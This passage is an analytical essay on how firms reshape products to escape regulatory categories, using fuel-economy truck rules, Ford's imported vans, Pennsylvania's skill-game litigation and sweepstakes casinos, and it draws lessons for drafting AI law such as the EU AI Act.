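# How firms design products around regulatory categories, and what AI law can learn

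## Category rules and why firms design products around them

Many laws are *category rules*, meaning that their duties apply only to things that fit a defined category or cross a defined line. Gambling law covers whoever runs a slot machine but mostly doesn't cover arcade games. Employment law protects employees much more than contractors. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves its heaviest duties for the systems and models it classes as risky. Complying with these duties costs money, so a firm near the line has a reason to change its product, contracts or corporate structure to end up on the cheaper side.

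Under American fuel economy law around 2001, a carmaker's passenger cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon, while its light trucks had to average only 20.7. DaimlerChrysler's PT Cruiser was a small car that shared its platform with the Dodge Neon. CBS News' *Cars, Trucks And Cheating* reported that the company flattened the rear floor and made the back seats removable, which was enough for regulators to classify the vehicle as a truck. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), an older vehicle counted as a light truck if its seats could be removed, with a screwdriver or wrench if necessary, to leave a flat surface running to the back of the interior.

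The PT Cruiser got 27 miles per gallon, just short of the car standard but well above the truck standard, so counting it as a truck raised the company's truck average. A Sierra Club critic told CBS News that each one sold let the company sell another gas guzzler. The actual trade was a little worse than one for one because the federal formula averages fuel burned per mile. About five PT Cruisers made room for three sport utility vehicles at 15 miles per gallon.

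The removable seat was the *trigger*, the fact that decides whether a product comes under a category rule. It was also a *proxy*, something easy to measure that a law uses in place of the harm it is meant to prevent, which here was wasted fuel. The law was more lenient toward vehicles that burn more fuel because they do cargo work, and it treated a removable seat as a sign of cargo work. Other laws drew the line elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency still treated the PT Cruiser as a car for pollution purposes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the fuel economy program, told a manufacturer in a letter that easily removable seats and a flat floor made its vehicle a light truck for fuel economy, but that the safety standards had their own definitions.

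### Compliance, avoidance and evasion

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the PT Cruiser as a precedent for what AI firms might do. It describes the company removing the seats after import to avoid a tariff, which seems to be a mix-up with a Ford van. The van should be discussed separately because the two cases fall on opposite sides of a legal line.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*, Ford imported Transit Connect cargo vans from Turkey between 2009 and 2013 with temporary rear seats, declared them as passenger vehicles, and paid a 2.5% duty instead of 25%. The seats were removed right after customs clearance. Ford first won in the trade court, but according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024), the appeals court called the seats an "artifice"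 and refused to treat them as legitimate tariff engineering, the accepted practice of shaping goods to attract a lower duty. Ford agreed to pay $365 million in a settlement that included no finding of liability.

A firm *complies* when it accepts the category and performs the duties. It *avoids* when it changes the facts so that the duties do not apply, and reports those facts truthfully. It *evades* when the duties apply and it hides or misstates something to escape them. DaimlerChrysler avoided the duties, because any owner could remove the seats. The government accused Ford of evading them by installing seats that no passenger would ever use. Two courts disagreed about the van, which suggests that the boundary between avoidance and evasion can be thin.

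*Avoision* is conduct in that border zone, which obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The legal scholar Leo Katz explored it in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains*, and Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of acts "hovering in the limbo between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion". The Boston Fed's *From Our Bookshelf* (1999) retells one of his puzzles, in which a shoemaker wants to give his son $1,000 a year and deduct it from his taxes. Gifts are not deductible, so his lawyer suggests giving the son $10,000 and borrowing it back, which turns the yearly $1,000 into interest on a loan. Every step is real, and the family ends up about where a plain gift would have left it. Yew and colleagues turn the idea into three conditions: the conduct obeys the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense for the firm.

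*Regulatory arbitrage* overlaps with avoision but describes the technique. Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines it as exploiting a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment, by restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Under this definition, a firm that honestly leaves a category by changing what it actually does is not engaged in arbitrage, because the substance has changed along with the form. Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019) gives Uber's arrangements for keeping drivers out of the employee category as an example of arbitrage.

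Ordinary financial arbitrage tends to close the price gap it exploits, because traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) points out that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect. Two equivalent transactions can continue to cost different amounts because the law maintains the difference, so a redesign can pay off year after year.

### Rules, standards and where loopholes come from

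Lawmakers could leave firms less to design around by writing vaguer laws. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic analysis of that choice. A rule's content is set in advance, like a speed limit of 55, while a standard's content is set after the act, when a judge decides whether a driver went at a reasonable speed. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply, because people must guess what they require and adjudicators must work it out case by case. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or very detailed. The vehicle regulations contained both types. Deciding whether a vehicle was a passenger automobile, one "manufactured primarily for" carrying up to ten people, required judgement, while the flat-floor test could be checked by looking inside the car.

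Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, compares legal rules to voting rules. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once, and Katz traces most loopholes to similar problems. He rejects the usual view, that loopholes arise because rules are overinclusive (they catch harmless things) or underinclusive (they miss harmful ones) and lawyers exploit the misfit. He calls this view the "mismatch theory" in a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, prove formally that all reasonable legal systems can be manipulated by schemes that involve no lying and no breach, and that anti-evasion rules can have only limited success.

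If misfit is the only problem, better drafting can fix it, but if Katz is right, closing one loophole leaves others open. The PT Cruiser fits the misfit theory well, since a removable seat is a poor guide to whether anyone hauls cargo. But Katz's result casts doubt on whether a better seat test would have prevented workarounds. Neither view establishes how much a workaround will cost the firm, and drafters can affect that cost.

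### Four parts that a firm can change

Firms design products around all four parts of a category rule: the feature it tests, the unit it counts, the event that triggers the duty, and the party who bears it.

The feature may be physical, like the seat, or it may be a number, a purpose or a degree of control. Makers of slot-style machines in Pennsylvania added an element of skill, and Uber altered its app to make its drivers look more independent. The 2006 fuel economy regulations left out trucks rated above 8,500 pounds, and CBS News found that most Chevrolet Suburbans and all Ford Excursions were just heavy enough to be exempt. Some of the least fuel-efficient vehicles therefore had no fuel economy requirement, and leaving them out also made the truck average look better.

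The *unit* is whatever the law measures or adds up. Fuel economy law measures a manufacturer's whole truck fleet for a model year, so a fuel-efficient vehicle could offset an inefficient one. If the law had measured each model separately, reclassifying the PT Cruiser would not have helped the company's large SUVs. Compute thresholds in AI law are set at an amount of arithmetic used to train a model, so much depends on which arithmetic counts towards the total.

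The *event* is the act or moment that triggers the duty, such as import, sale or public release. Ford's seats had to be in place only at the port. Under the AI Act, events include placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service there and using its output there.

The *party* is whoever must carry out the duties. The AI Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or model and markets it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, which uses a system under its own authority. A firm that can make someone else the provider avoids the provider's duties without changing the product.

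### When a redesign pays

The firm's choice comes down to an inequality. Redesign pays when

**B > C + L + E**

where B is the burden saved by leaving the category, C the cost of the redesign, L the value that the product loses, and E the expected penalty. E is the probability that the authorities reject the new classification multiplied by what the firm then pays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm sells 100,000 devices a year and the category costs it $60 per device, so B is $6 million. The redesign costs $1.5 million, and the firm loses $2 million in profit because some buyers like the new version less. Its lawyers estimate a 10% chance that the regulator will reject the change, which would cost $15 million, so E is $1.5 million. The right-hand side totals $5 million, so the firm gains $1 million in the first year. The gain rises to $2.5 million in the second year because the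 redesign is already paid for, which is why Partnoy's lasting wedge matters. Large sellers have the most to gain because B grows with sales while C mostly does not.

Each kind of legal response works on one of these terms. The figures below, also invented, change one term at a time.

| Legal response | Term changed | First-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +$1.0m |
| Smaller difference between the duties on either side of the line | B falls to $4.5m | −$0.5m |
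| Designation: the regulator may place a product in the category by name, and the firm sees a 30% chance of it | B falls to $4.2m | −$0.8m |
| Rebuttable presumption: the product is in the category until the firm proves otherwise | C rises to $2.2m | +$0.3m |
| Test of what the product can do, so that escaping means giving up something buyers want | L rises to $3.5m | −$0.5m |
| Anti-circumvention clause: authorities may disregard steps taken to escape the law, and the chance of rejection rises to 25% | E rises to $3.75m | −$1.25m |

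Whether the redesign remains worthwhile depends on the size of the change. At these figures, the presumption reduces the gain but doesn't eliminate it. Ford's settlement gives a rough idea of E in practice. Trade Law Daily put the restitution of lost duties at about $183 million and the penalties at a little over $181 million. With a penalty roughly equal to the duty saved, an importer that thought its chance of getting caught was below one half would still expect to save money, leaving aside legal fees and the cost of the seats.

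The AI Act combines a large B with large fines for open breach. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. They argue that this pushes firms towards conduct that respects the letter of the law. Fleischer's limits on arbitrage, listed in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), include professional, ethical and political constraints as well as legal rules and transaction costs. A lawyer who refuses to sign the opinion raises C, and a scheme blatant enough to provoke new legislation shortens the time over which the firm collects B.

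Regulators made it harder for vehicles to qualify as light trucks, but qualifying was still worthwhile. From model year 2011, a flat floor was no longer enough. A vehicle generally needed either three rows of seats that folded to make room for cargo, or ground clearance plus four-wheel drive or a weight rating above 6,000 pounds. The U.S. Department of Energy estimated that the vehicles likely to move back into the car category made up about 6% of sales. By December 2025, 68% of the light-duty fleet met the truck definition, according to NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025), a proposal to rewrite the program. NHTSA said most of those vehicles could not realistically go off road and had features "solely to meet regulatory definitions". It also blamed the car and truck split for the near disappearance of the station wagon. "Solely" is probably too strong,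 since NHTSA was arguing for weaker standards and many families want all-wheel drive or a third row for their own reasons.

The proposal would have replaced some technology tests with performance tests such as clearance, payload and towing, in an attempt to raise L. NHTSA's final *SAFE Vehicles Rule III* (2026), signed in September, also amends vehicle classification. Congress had already dropped the fine for missing the standards in July 2025, as MPR News' *The Trump administration weakens fuel efficiency standards for new cars* (2026) explains. The fine was part of B rather than E because it penalized carmakers for missing the standards, not for misclassifying vehicles. Without it, truck status saves a carmaker very little under this program.

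### When avoidance does no harm

Some redesigns achieve the law's purpose. A paint maker that removes lead from its paint to escape a lead-paint rule also removes the harm the rule targets. Clear category boundaries also let firms plan. Saab's American arm asked NHTSA whether a vehicle still being designed would qualify as a light truck, describing two possible seating layouts and the load floor each would leave. Engineers can design a vehicle around the answer to such a question. Kaplow similarly argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can cheaply find out how it applies to what they plan to do.

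Two questions help separate useful redesigns from empty ones: whether the change reduces the harm, and whether the firm would keep it if the law disappeared. Both questions are needed. The paint maker might well go back to lead without the law, but its reformulation is not a dodge, because it does reduce the harm. Ford's rear seats fail both tests, since they did nothing to serve the tariff's purpose and were removed within days. The PT Cruiser is a harder case. Its flat floor saved no fuel, but removable seats are useful, and DaimlerChrysler might have kept them anyway. When a redesign does not reduce the harm but buyers want it for its own sake, it is weak evidence of gaming and better evidence that the category line is badly placed.

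The removal of the fine may serve as a rough experiment on the second question. If carmakers keep fitting all-wheel drive and third rows without it, buyers presumably wanted those features all along. The results will be slow to arrive and hard to interpret, because vehicle designs last for years and a later Congress could bring the fine back.

The first question is also easy to get wrong because it requires deciding whose harm to count. According to NHTSA's 2025 proposal, the program's early standards led manufacturers to make cars smaller and lighter. Those cars burned less fuel, as Congress intended, but their occupants faced a higher risk of injury or death in a crash.

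## Adding a skill feature to a slot machine

Pennsylvania's Crimes Code makes it a misdemeanor to make, sell, lease or set up a slot machine or any "device to be used for gambling purposes". The code defines neither term, whereas the PT Cruiser's designers could look up the flat-floor test in a regulation. Judges therefore had to decide what made a machine a gambling device, and their answer gave manufacturers a feature to design around. One company used it so successfully that by 2026 an estimated 70,000 "skill games" stood in the state's bars, clubs, gas stations and laundromats.

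### The three elements of gambling

The leading case is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *Commonwealth v. Two Electronic Poker Game Machines*. It concerned Electro-Sport, a machine that simulated parts of five-card draw poker. Justice David Wecht retold the case in the same court's majority opinion on skill games, *In re* (Wecht, 2026). Some lower courts had treated a machine as a gambling device in itself only if it had no use except gambling. The justices rejected that approach because people can play almost any machine for amusement. They looked instead for three elements: payment (legally, "consideration"), a result that depends on chance rather than skill, and a prize. A machine with all three is a gambling device, and the police may seize it.

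Electro-Sport took money and gave rewards, so the dispute was about chance. The lower court had held that a game was gambling only if chance alone decided the outcome. The justices thought that test too strict to be useful, since nearly every game involves some luck, including games that take years to learn. They adopted what became the *predominant factor test*, which treats a paid game with prizes as gambling when chance outweighs skill in deciding the outcome. "Skill can improve the outcome in Electro-Sport; it cannot determine it," the court wrote. A player who knew the odds would do better, but the machine dealt the cards at random, and nobody could bluff it or raise the stakes.

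A manufacturer could read that sentence as a design specification and keep the payment and the prize, as long as it built a machine on which skill *could* determine the outcome.

### Inside the Pennsylvania Skill machine

Pace-O-Matic, a Georgia company, develops the software for a machine called Pennsylvania Skill. The player sees three spinning reels and a table of payouts. Cash becomes points worth one cent each, and bets range from 8 cents to $4. Before deciding how much to bet, the player can preview the next spin but cannot change it. Once the reels stop, the player can turn one symbol into a wild card. Three matching symbols in a row win, across, down or diagonally, as in tic-tac-toe.

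The reels determine whether the board contains a winning line before the player places the wild card, even though placing it feels like a decision. The trial court in the 2026 litigation found this part of the game "predominately reliant on chance". The company based its legal case on what happens after a bad spin.

Whenever a spin pays back less than 105% of the bet, the machine offers a memory game called Follow Me, which resembles the electronic toy Simon. Colored dots on a three-by-three grid flash in a random order, and the player has to repeat the sequence. Each of the 25 rounds adds a step, so the last one requires repeating 25 steps without a mistake. A player who completes all 25 rounds receives 105% of the original bet, or $4.20 after losing $4 on the reels, so someone with a good enough memory never has to lose.

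The state's lawyers argued that the designers meant players to ignore the skill test, Follow Me. It "isn't there for the players; it's there for the lawyers," they wrote in the state's brief. The machine's general instructions do not mention Follow Me. By the time the prompt, "Touch Here to Follow Me", comes up, the player can already start another spin, and the prompt vanishes within seconds. A spin takes seconds, but the test takes about 12 minutes, partly because of pauses of about 14 seconds between rounds. The reward for completing it is at most 20 cents more than the player bet.

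The bar and the vending company defending the machines did not dispute how the feature works. They replied that the trial judge had found the state's experts biased and that the state had presented too little evidence of how people usually play. They also denied that Follow Me was tedious, arguing that people have paid to play Simon for nearly fifty years.

The 20-cent figure is correct but a little misleading. A player who has just lost $4 can leave with nothing or spend 12 minutes playing Follow Me to collect $4.20, which works out to $21 an hour. That is a decent reason to play the memory game after a large loss. But someone who lost every spin and then won every memory game would make at most about $1 an hour, so the game is a very bad reason to start playing the machine.

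If every player completed Follow Me after every bad spin, each machine would pay out at least 105% of what it took in, and no bar would want one. The business could still make money if some players used the feature, but it depended on most of them not using it, even though its legal defense was that they could.

This made the redesign cheap. In the inequality B > C + L + E, the cost of the change (C) was that of adding a memory game in software. The lost value (L) was close to zero, because players who wanted a slot machine could ignore Follow Me and keep spinning. The burden saved (B) was large, because operators of licensed slot machines pay a state tax of 34% of gross revenue plus a local share, and the main casino licenses start with a fee of $50 million. The state also confines licensed machines to casinos and some truck stops.

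### Why courts asked what a perfect player could do

In 2023, the trial judge in Dauphin County declined to consider how people usually use the machine. The judge reasoned that the owner or distributor has no control over that, so the classification had to depend "solely on the machines themselves". Nobody disputed that a patient and skillful player could come out ahead on every play, and the judge thought that was enough.

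This has some merit. The 1983 test depended on the characteristics of the machine. If players' habits counted as well, the same machine might be legal in a bar with attentive customers and illegal in a bar with less attentive ones. A chess machine would start to look like a gambling device if enough bad players put money into it.

But this approach lets a manufacturer pass the test with a skill feature that hardly anyone uses. AI law faces a similar problem when a firm adds a human reviewer who can overrule a system but rarely does.

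Courts could have classified the machine as a game of chance without studying players, by reading "outcome" to mean the winnings. The lower courts took it to mean whether the player ends up ahead. Justice Christine Donohue, who wrote separately in 2026, looked at the winnings instead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), she concluded that chance predominates both in whether a player becomes eligible for winnings and in how large they are. A player with perfect recall earns a 5% profit, but any bigger win depends on the reels. On her view, Pennsylvania Skill fails the predominant factor test even when the player is perfect. The majority, which decided the case on other grounds, said it did not take issue with how she applied the test.

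### An arranged seizure

Pace-O-Matic needed a court to accept its reading of the law before bars would take the machines. Pennsylvania has no procedure for asking a court to classify a game, so the company needed a legal dispute. *Skill games' roots in Pa. trace to allegedly arranged Beaver County raid* (Hamill, 2026) reports that the company's lawyer at the time, Wayne DeLuca, had the idea of having the state police seize a machine. He chose Beaver County partly because gambling "wasn't a big, offensive thing" there. In November 2013, troopers took a table-top machine off the bar of the American Italian Club in Aliquippa. DeLuca later testified that he had been assured that nobody would be arrested, and Pace-O-Matic itself described the plan in a federal trademark case. The state police declined to say whether they had worked with the company.

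After a trial of a couple of hours, Judge Harry Knafelc ruled in December 2014 that winning depended predominantly on skill. He told Hamill that the decision was very easy and that he made a mistake perhaps one time in 20 when he played the game himself. His low error rate is hard to reconcile with the state's later claim that Follow Me is unreasonably difficult, though the police say the 2013 machine was an earlier version.

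The county's prosecutors did not appeal. One said it had seemed like a local issue. Another said nobody had told them about the arrangement, and that they might have appealed if they had known. David Harris, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, pointed out to Hamill that courts require the two sides of a case to have genuinely opposed interests. The manufacturer got the ruling it wanted from a court that had not heard the strongest case against the machine.

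The ruling mattered little as precedent, but it was useful sales material. One operator told the state's gambling regulator that a manufacturer had approached him with a copy of it. Pace-O-Matic's website presented the case as proof that the game was legal, and the company promised to indemnify bars and operators against claims that it was illegal. The judge's opinion and the promise of indemnity made the expected penalty (E) look small to a bar owner deciding whether to host a machine.

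Staying out of the gambling category also affected the hiring of former police officers. State law makes officers who enforce gambling rules wait two years before working for the businesses concerned. The corporal whom DeLuca had called in 2013 retired in March 2018 and joined Pace-O-Matic that May. The company said the restriction covers only licensed firms and license applicants, and that it was neither.

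### The 2017 amendment

Pennsylvania's legislature had legalized casino slot machines in 2004 through the Gaming Act, which also created the Gaming Control Board to license and police them. Unlike the Crimes Code, the Act defined a slot machine, and its definition covered machines that take payment and may pay out "by reason of skill or application of the element of chance or both". Whether a machine involved skill therefore arguably never mattered under the Act.

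In October 2017, as Pennsylvania Skill was spreading, the legislature added two more terms. A *skill slot machine* is one in which the player's skill is "the predominant factor in affecting the outcome". A *hybrid slot machine* is one in which skill and chance both affect the outcome. The drafters had used the courts' own test but covered both of its possible results, so a machine would still be some kind of slot machine however much skill a manufacturer added.

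This change fixed the rule's wording on the machine's features about as thoroughly as drafting could. Pace-O-Matic's defenders responded with an argument about the company instead, claiming that the Gaming Act did not apply to a company without a license.

The question came to court after police in Philadelphia seized machines in 2017 and 2018. Pace-O-Matic sued for a declaration that its game was legal, and the state's Department of Revenue counterclaimed that the company was making and supplying slot machines without a license. In 2019, the Commonwealth Court, an intermediate appeals court, readily agreed that the machine fit the Act's definition of a slot machine, but concluded that the Act did not apply because it regulated only licensed slot machines in licensed facilities.

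The court pointed to the Act's constant references to "licensed" entities and facilities. The Act offers slot machine licenses only to racetracks, casinos and resort hotels, which the judges took as a sign that legislators were not thinking about taverns. The court also noted that the sponsor of the 2017 bill, asked in debate whether it would outlaw the skill games already in truck stops and clubs, had replied "I do not believe so". The judges also did not want to read the Act as implicitly replacing the Crimes Code's ban on illegal gambling, and they left open whether the machine broke that ban.

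In December 2019 liquor enforcement agents seized three Pennsylvania Skill machines and $525 from a sports bar in Dauphin County. In 2023 the Commonwealth Court considered whether the machines were illegal gambling devices under the Crimes Code. The court used the dictionary meaning of "slot machine" and decided that the machines fell outside it because they included a memory game, Follow Me. It refused to apply the Gaming Act's broader definition to a criminal statute. Under the predominant factor test, it agreed with the trial judge that Follow Me had "eliminated the chance element", since the game was available after every losing spin and a player could win it every time.

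| Ruling | Gaming Act | Crimes Code |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver County, 2014 | Not decided | Legal, because skill predominates |
| Commonwealth Court, 2019 | A slot machine, but the Act covers only licensed ones | Left open |
| Commonwealth Court, 2023 | Definition not used | Legal, because it is neither a slot machine nor a gambling device |
| Supreme Court, 2026 | A slot machine, and the Act applies | Illegal, whatever the role of skill |

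By the end of 2023, Pennsylvania Skill was not a slot machine under the law that applied to it, although it met the definition in another law that did not apply.

The rulings did not protect everything sold as a skill game. In a separate criminal case, two companies agreed to dissolve and forfeit $5 million after investigators seized nearly 400 devices in western Pennsylvania. The state's Office of Attorney General described the devices as slot machines "essentially dressed up as skill games".

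The 2017 drafters defined skill slot machines in the Gaming Act but left "slot machine" undefined in the Crimes Code. A sentence giving the term the same meaning in both laws would have removed the main ground for the 2023 ruling. The drafters also did not state that the licensing law applies to people without a license, presumably because they thought it was obvious.

Better drafting might not have been enough, though. The Act already said that "no person" may manufacture slot machines for use in the state without a license, and the Commonwealth Court disregarded that provision. Procedural rules then delayed a correction. The 2019 decision was not a final order, so the Supreme Court threw out an early appeal in July 2023 and could not take the case until 2024. The police began enforcing the amendment against the machines in October 2026, almost nine years after it became law.

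### The Supreme Court's reversal

On June 15, 2026 the Supreme Court reversed both rulings. Wecht's opinion treats the Crimes Code and the Gaming Act as one scheme. The Crimes Code bans slot machines except for activity "lawfully conducted" under the Gaming Act, and the Gaming Act overrides the ban only where the two conflict, so "slot machine" must mean the same thing in both. The shared definition includes skill and hybrid machines, so the predominant factor test doesn't determine whether something is a slot machine. The test may still matter for other devices that no statute defines.

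Wecht called it absurd to exempt people from a licensing law because they have no license. He wrote that, under the Commonwealth Court's logic, someone could move every slot machine from a casino to a backyard and run an unlicensed casino there without breaking the Gaming Act.

Pace-O-Matic's best argument relied on the definition of a slot machine, which lists any "contrivance, terminal, machine or other device approved by the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board". If "approved by" applies to the whole list, a machine that the Board has never approved is not a slot machine. The majority accepted that this reading was possible but preferred to apply the phrase only to "other device", partly because no comma separates them. It also objected that the company's reading would limit the ban on unlicensed manufacture to machines the Board had already approved, so anyone could avoid regulation by not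 applying. Drafters can avoid the problem by defining a product by what it is or does. If the definition includes official approval, a firm can argue that ignoring the regulator takes its product out of the category.

Press accounts differ on the vote because the court decided two appeals together. The Mon Valley Independent's *Skill games decision in Pa. could ban arcade games without legislative regulation* (2026) reported a 4–2 majority, which was the vote on the Gaming Act appeal. The vote on the Crimes Code appeal was 6–0. Justice Kevin Dougherty took no part in either.

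Justice Kevin Brobson, joined by Justice Sallie Updyke Mundy, agreed that the machines were illegal under the Crimes Code but dissented on the Gaming Act appeal. The Department of Revenue had argued in part that the company needed manufacturer and supplier licenses. Brobson would have upheld the 2019 result on the narrower ground that the state does not offer those licenses to firms that put machines in unlicensed places. Wecht answered that a company that could never get the licenses was plainly operating outside the law, as the Department had been trying to show.

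Donohue agreed with both results but wanted to keep the predominant factor test. The Crimes Code allows forfeiture of a "gambling device", and in her view some slot machines might be harmless, so a court should still check whether chance predominates before letting the police keep one. The majority's rule treats a slot machine as a gambling device however much skill it involves. Her approach could matter to the next manufacturer, because a machine whose prizes really depended on skill might not count as one.

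### Arcade games and pinball

The machines' defenders warned that the ruling would outlaw family arcades. The Gaming Act's definition counts "merchandise or anything of value whatsoever" as a reward, and since 2017 it has covered games of skill. A Skee-Ball machine that takes a token and gives out tickets for a stuffed animal seems to fit that definition. The state's lawyers called this argument the "Chuck E. Cheese defense", after the chain of children's restaurants.

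Wecht conceded that such games might qualify in theory. He noted that in 1993 the court had found no gambling at a pizza shop whose machines awarded tokens for children's prizes, because the prizes were always worth less than the cost of playing. That case predates the Gaming Act's definition, however, so it may not protect arcades now. If the legislature's words led to raids on arcades, he wrote, "then so be it". Courts could deal with challenges when they arose, and the legislature could add an exemption. Bruce Antkowiak, a law professor, said in News From The States that the games are gambling devices unless the law changes. The outlet listed pinball, golf simulators and claw machines among the games at risk.

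The successive tests treat pinball differently. Under the old lower-court approach, which required a machine to be useless for anything but gambling, a pinball table fell outside the definition because people play pinball for fun. Under the 1983 test, it fell outside if skill outweighed chance or if there was no real prize. Under the 2026 ruling, skill no longer helps, so only the prize matters. A table that awards nothing is still outside the definition, but the status of one that awards a free game depends on whether free play is something of value.

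Other states have dealt with this by writing exemptions based on the prize. Alabama exempts certain devices that award noncash merchandise, toys, novelties or gift certificates, and Texas has what its courts call the "fuzzy animal exception". A slot machine maker would lose more money by redesigning its machines to fit this kind of exemption than to pass Pennsylvania's skill test. Adding Follow Me took nothing away from people who wanted to gamble, but replacing cash with stuffed animals would drive most of them off. These exemptions are weaker when they allow prizes that are close to cash, such as Alabama's gift certificates, which many players would value almost as much as money.

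### After the October deadline

The Supreme Court delayed its order for 120 days, until October 13, 2026, because thousands of people had reasonably relied on the lower courts' rulings. In 2025 it had already barred the Gaming Control Board from counting involvement in skill games against the character of license applicants. Pace-O-Matic (2026) said more than 10,000 small businesses and clubs would be the real victims of the decision.

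The delay also gave the legislature a chance to legalize the machines, and many members wanted to. Spotlight PA (2026) cited an estimate from the state's Independent Fiscal Office that taxing them could eventually raise more than $1 billion a year. But the Democratic House and the Republican Senate could not agree on how to tax and regulate them, according to The Express' *The legislature didn’t act on skill games* (2026). Four legislators unsuccessfully asked the court for another 120 days. With the two-year session nearly over, a new law before the end of 2026 was unlikely.

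Casinos had asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court two years earlier to tax every slot machine operator or none, because they were paying the tax and operators of the 70,000 skill games were not. *Casinos’ Slot Machine Tax Case Booted by Pennsylvania Justices* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the court dismissed the petition in August.

A week before the deadline, *Pennsylvania Police Say Switched-Off Skill Games Can Still Be Seized* (Tupikova, 2026) reported that Pace-O-Matic planned one more small redesign, in which it would disable its terminals rather than remove them. But the Pennsylvania State Police warned in *PSP Reminds Businesses and Establishments Across the Commonwealth* (2026) that unplugging a working machine was not enough, and that owners risked seizure and prosecution from October 14.

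In a little over three weeks, troopers visited 12,202 places, found no skill games at 12,134 (99.4%), and seized 14 machines and $1,913, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State Police* (2026). These are the police's own figures, and because they count premises, they don't show where the 70,000 machines went. Even so, they suggest that enforcement was never the difficult part. Bars that had hosted the machines for years gave them up within weeks once the law's meaning was settled and prosecution looked likely.

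In November, the police also warned owners that cashless sweepstakes devices, a different kind of machine, were still illegal (Tupikova, 2026, *Pennsylvania Skill Games Gone From Almost Every Venue, Police Say*).

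## Removing one element of the legal definition: sweepstakes and preview games

Pace-O-Matic kept its machine out of the gambling category for years by adding a skill feature. Other operators kept the game the same and changed the transaction around it so that, on paper, one of the three elements of gambling was missing. Online sweepstakes casinos removed the payment, and the maker of a "preview" slot machine tried to remove the chance. Companies that sell contracts on sports results kept both elements and argued that only a federal agency could regulate them, so state gambling law did not apply.

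### Two currencies and a free way in

A sweepstakes is a prize draw that a business runs to promote something it sells. Businesses can generally run one without a gambling license if people can enter without buying anything. In McDonald's Monopoly promotion, for example, people could request game codes online or by mail, according to the Border Belt Independent.

A *sweepstakes casino* is a website that applies the same principle to slots and other casino games. It has two currencies, which operators usually call Gold Coins and Sweeps Coins. With invented prices, it works roughly like this:

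1. The player pays $20 for 20,000 Gold Coins, which work in the games but never convert into money.
2. The casino adds 20 Sweeps Coins as a free bonus.
3. The player bets the Sweeps Coins on the slots and wins or loses more of them.
4. The player redeems Sweeps Coin winnings for $1 each.
5. Anyone who does not want to pay can mail in a request and receive a few Sweeps Coins for nothing.

Gaming Intelligence's *Sweepstake casino ban applies to platforms that offer dual-currency system* reports that operators have long maintained that the dual-currency system is a lawful promotion. They argue that the site offers two separate games. In their view, the Gold Coin game has payment and chance but no prize, while the Sweeps Coin game has chance and a prize but no payment, because the coins were a bonus and anyone could have requested some by mail for the price of a stamp.

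Viewed as one transaction, the purchase gives the player $20 worth of casino chips for $20. As with the memory game in Pennsylvania, the legal argument requires the mail-in route, but the business makes money only if few players use it.

### The state bans of 2025 and 2026

Montana banned sweepstakes casinos in May 2025. Twelve states had such bills at the time, and only Montana had passed one, according to Sweepsy (2025). By the end of the year, California, Connecticut, Nevada, New Jersey and New York had also banned them, according to Rivera's *New York Officially Bans Sweepstakes Casinos*. Indiana, Maine, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana followed in 2026, bringing the total to eleven, although published counts differ slightly. Iowa gave its gambling regulator more power to pursue unlicensed operators.

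Most of these laws target the pair of currencies. Indiana's law has applied since July 2026 to online games that simulate a lottery or casino and use "a dual-currency or multi-currency system of payment", according to InfoLawGroup's *Sweepstakes Casino Laws in 2026* (2026). The state can fine anyone who knowingly runs such a game up to $100,000. Oklahoma's legislature overrode its governor's veto to ban online casino games that involve a "representative of value", according to Blockport's *Tennessee, Louisiana, Oklahoma Ban Sweepstakes Casinos; Iowa Acts*.

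A redesigned site could probably escape Indiana's wording more easily than Oklahoma's. Indiana's drafters anticipated a third currency but apparently not a site with only one. An operator could drop Gold Coins, sell something else, such as phone credit, and give Sweeps Coins away with it. It is doubtful that Indiana's wording covers this, though other gambling laws might. Oklahoma's wording fits any token that stands for money, regardless of how many currencies the site has. Maine addressed the payment argument directly. Its definition covers games with direct or indirect consideration, according to Blockport's *Maine ban on dual-currency sweepstakes triggers exits*, so a "free" coin that comes with a purchase would presumably count as paid for.

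So far, operators seem to have left the states that banned them instead of redesigning. Most had left New York before the governor signed its ban in December 2025, because the legislature had passed the bill in June, according to Legal Sports Report's *NY Sweepstakes Ban Bill Signed As Other States File For ’26* (2025). Illinois regulators got a similar result without a new ban by sending cease-and-desist letters to 65 operators. Some companies that left Illinois and California went back into other states.

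A website can leave a state at little cost by blocking customers there and selling the same product everywhere else. The lack of redesigns is therefore weak evidence that the law's wording is hard to design around. A redesign costs about the same whether it lets a firm back into one state or thirty, so firms have more reason to try one as more states ban the product.

### Showing the result before the player pays

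Since 2013, Florida's definition of a slot machine has covered games that players win by skill, so a memory game would not have avoided it. Blue Sky Games tried removing chance instead. The Florida First District Court of Appeal considered its machine, Version 67, in *Gator Coin II, Inc. v. Florida Department of Business and Professional Regulation* (2018). Gator Coin leased the machines to bars, and the regulator had told two of the bars to remove them.

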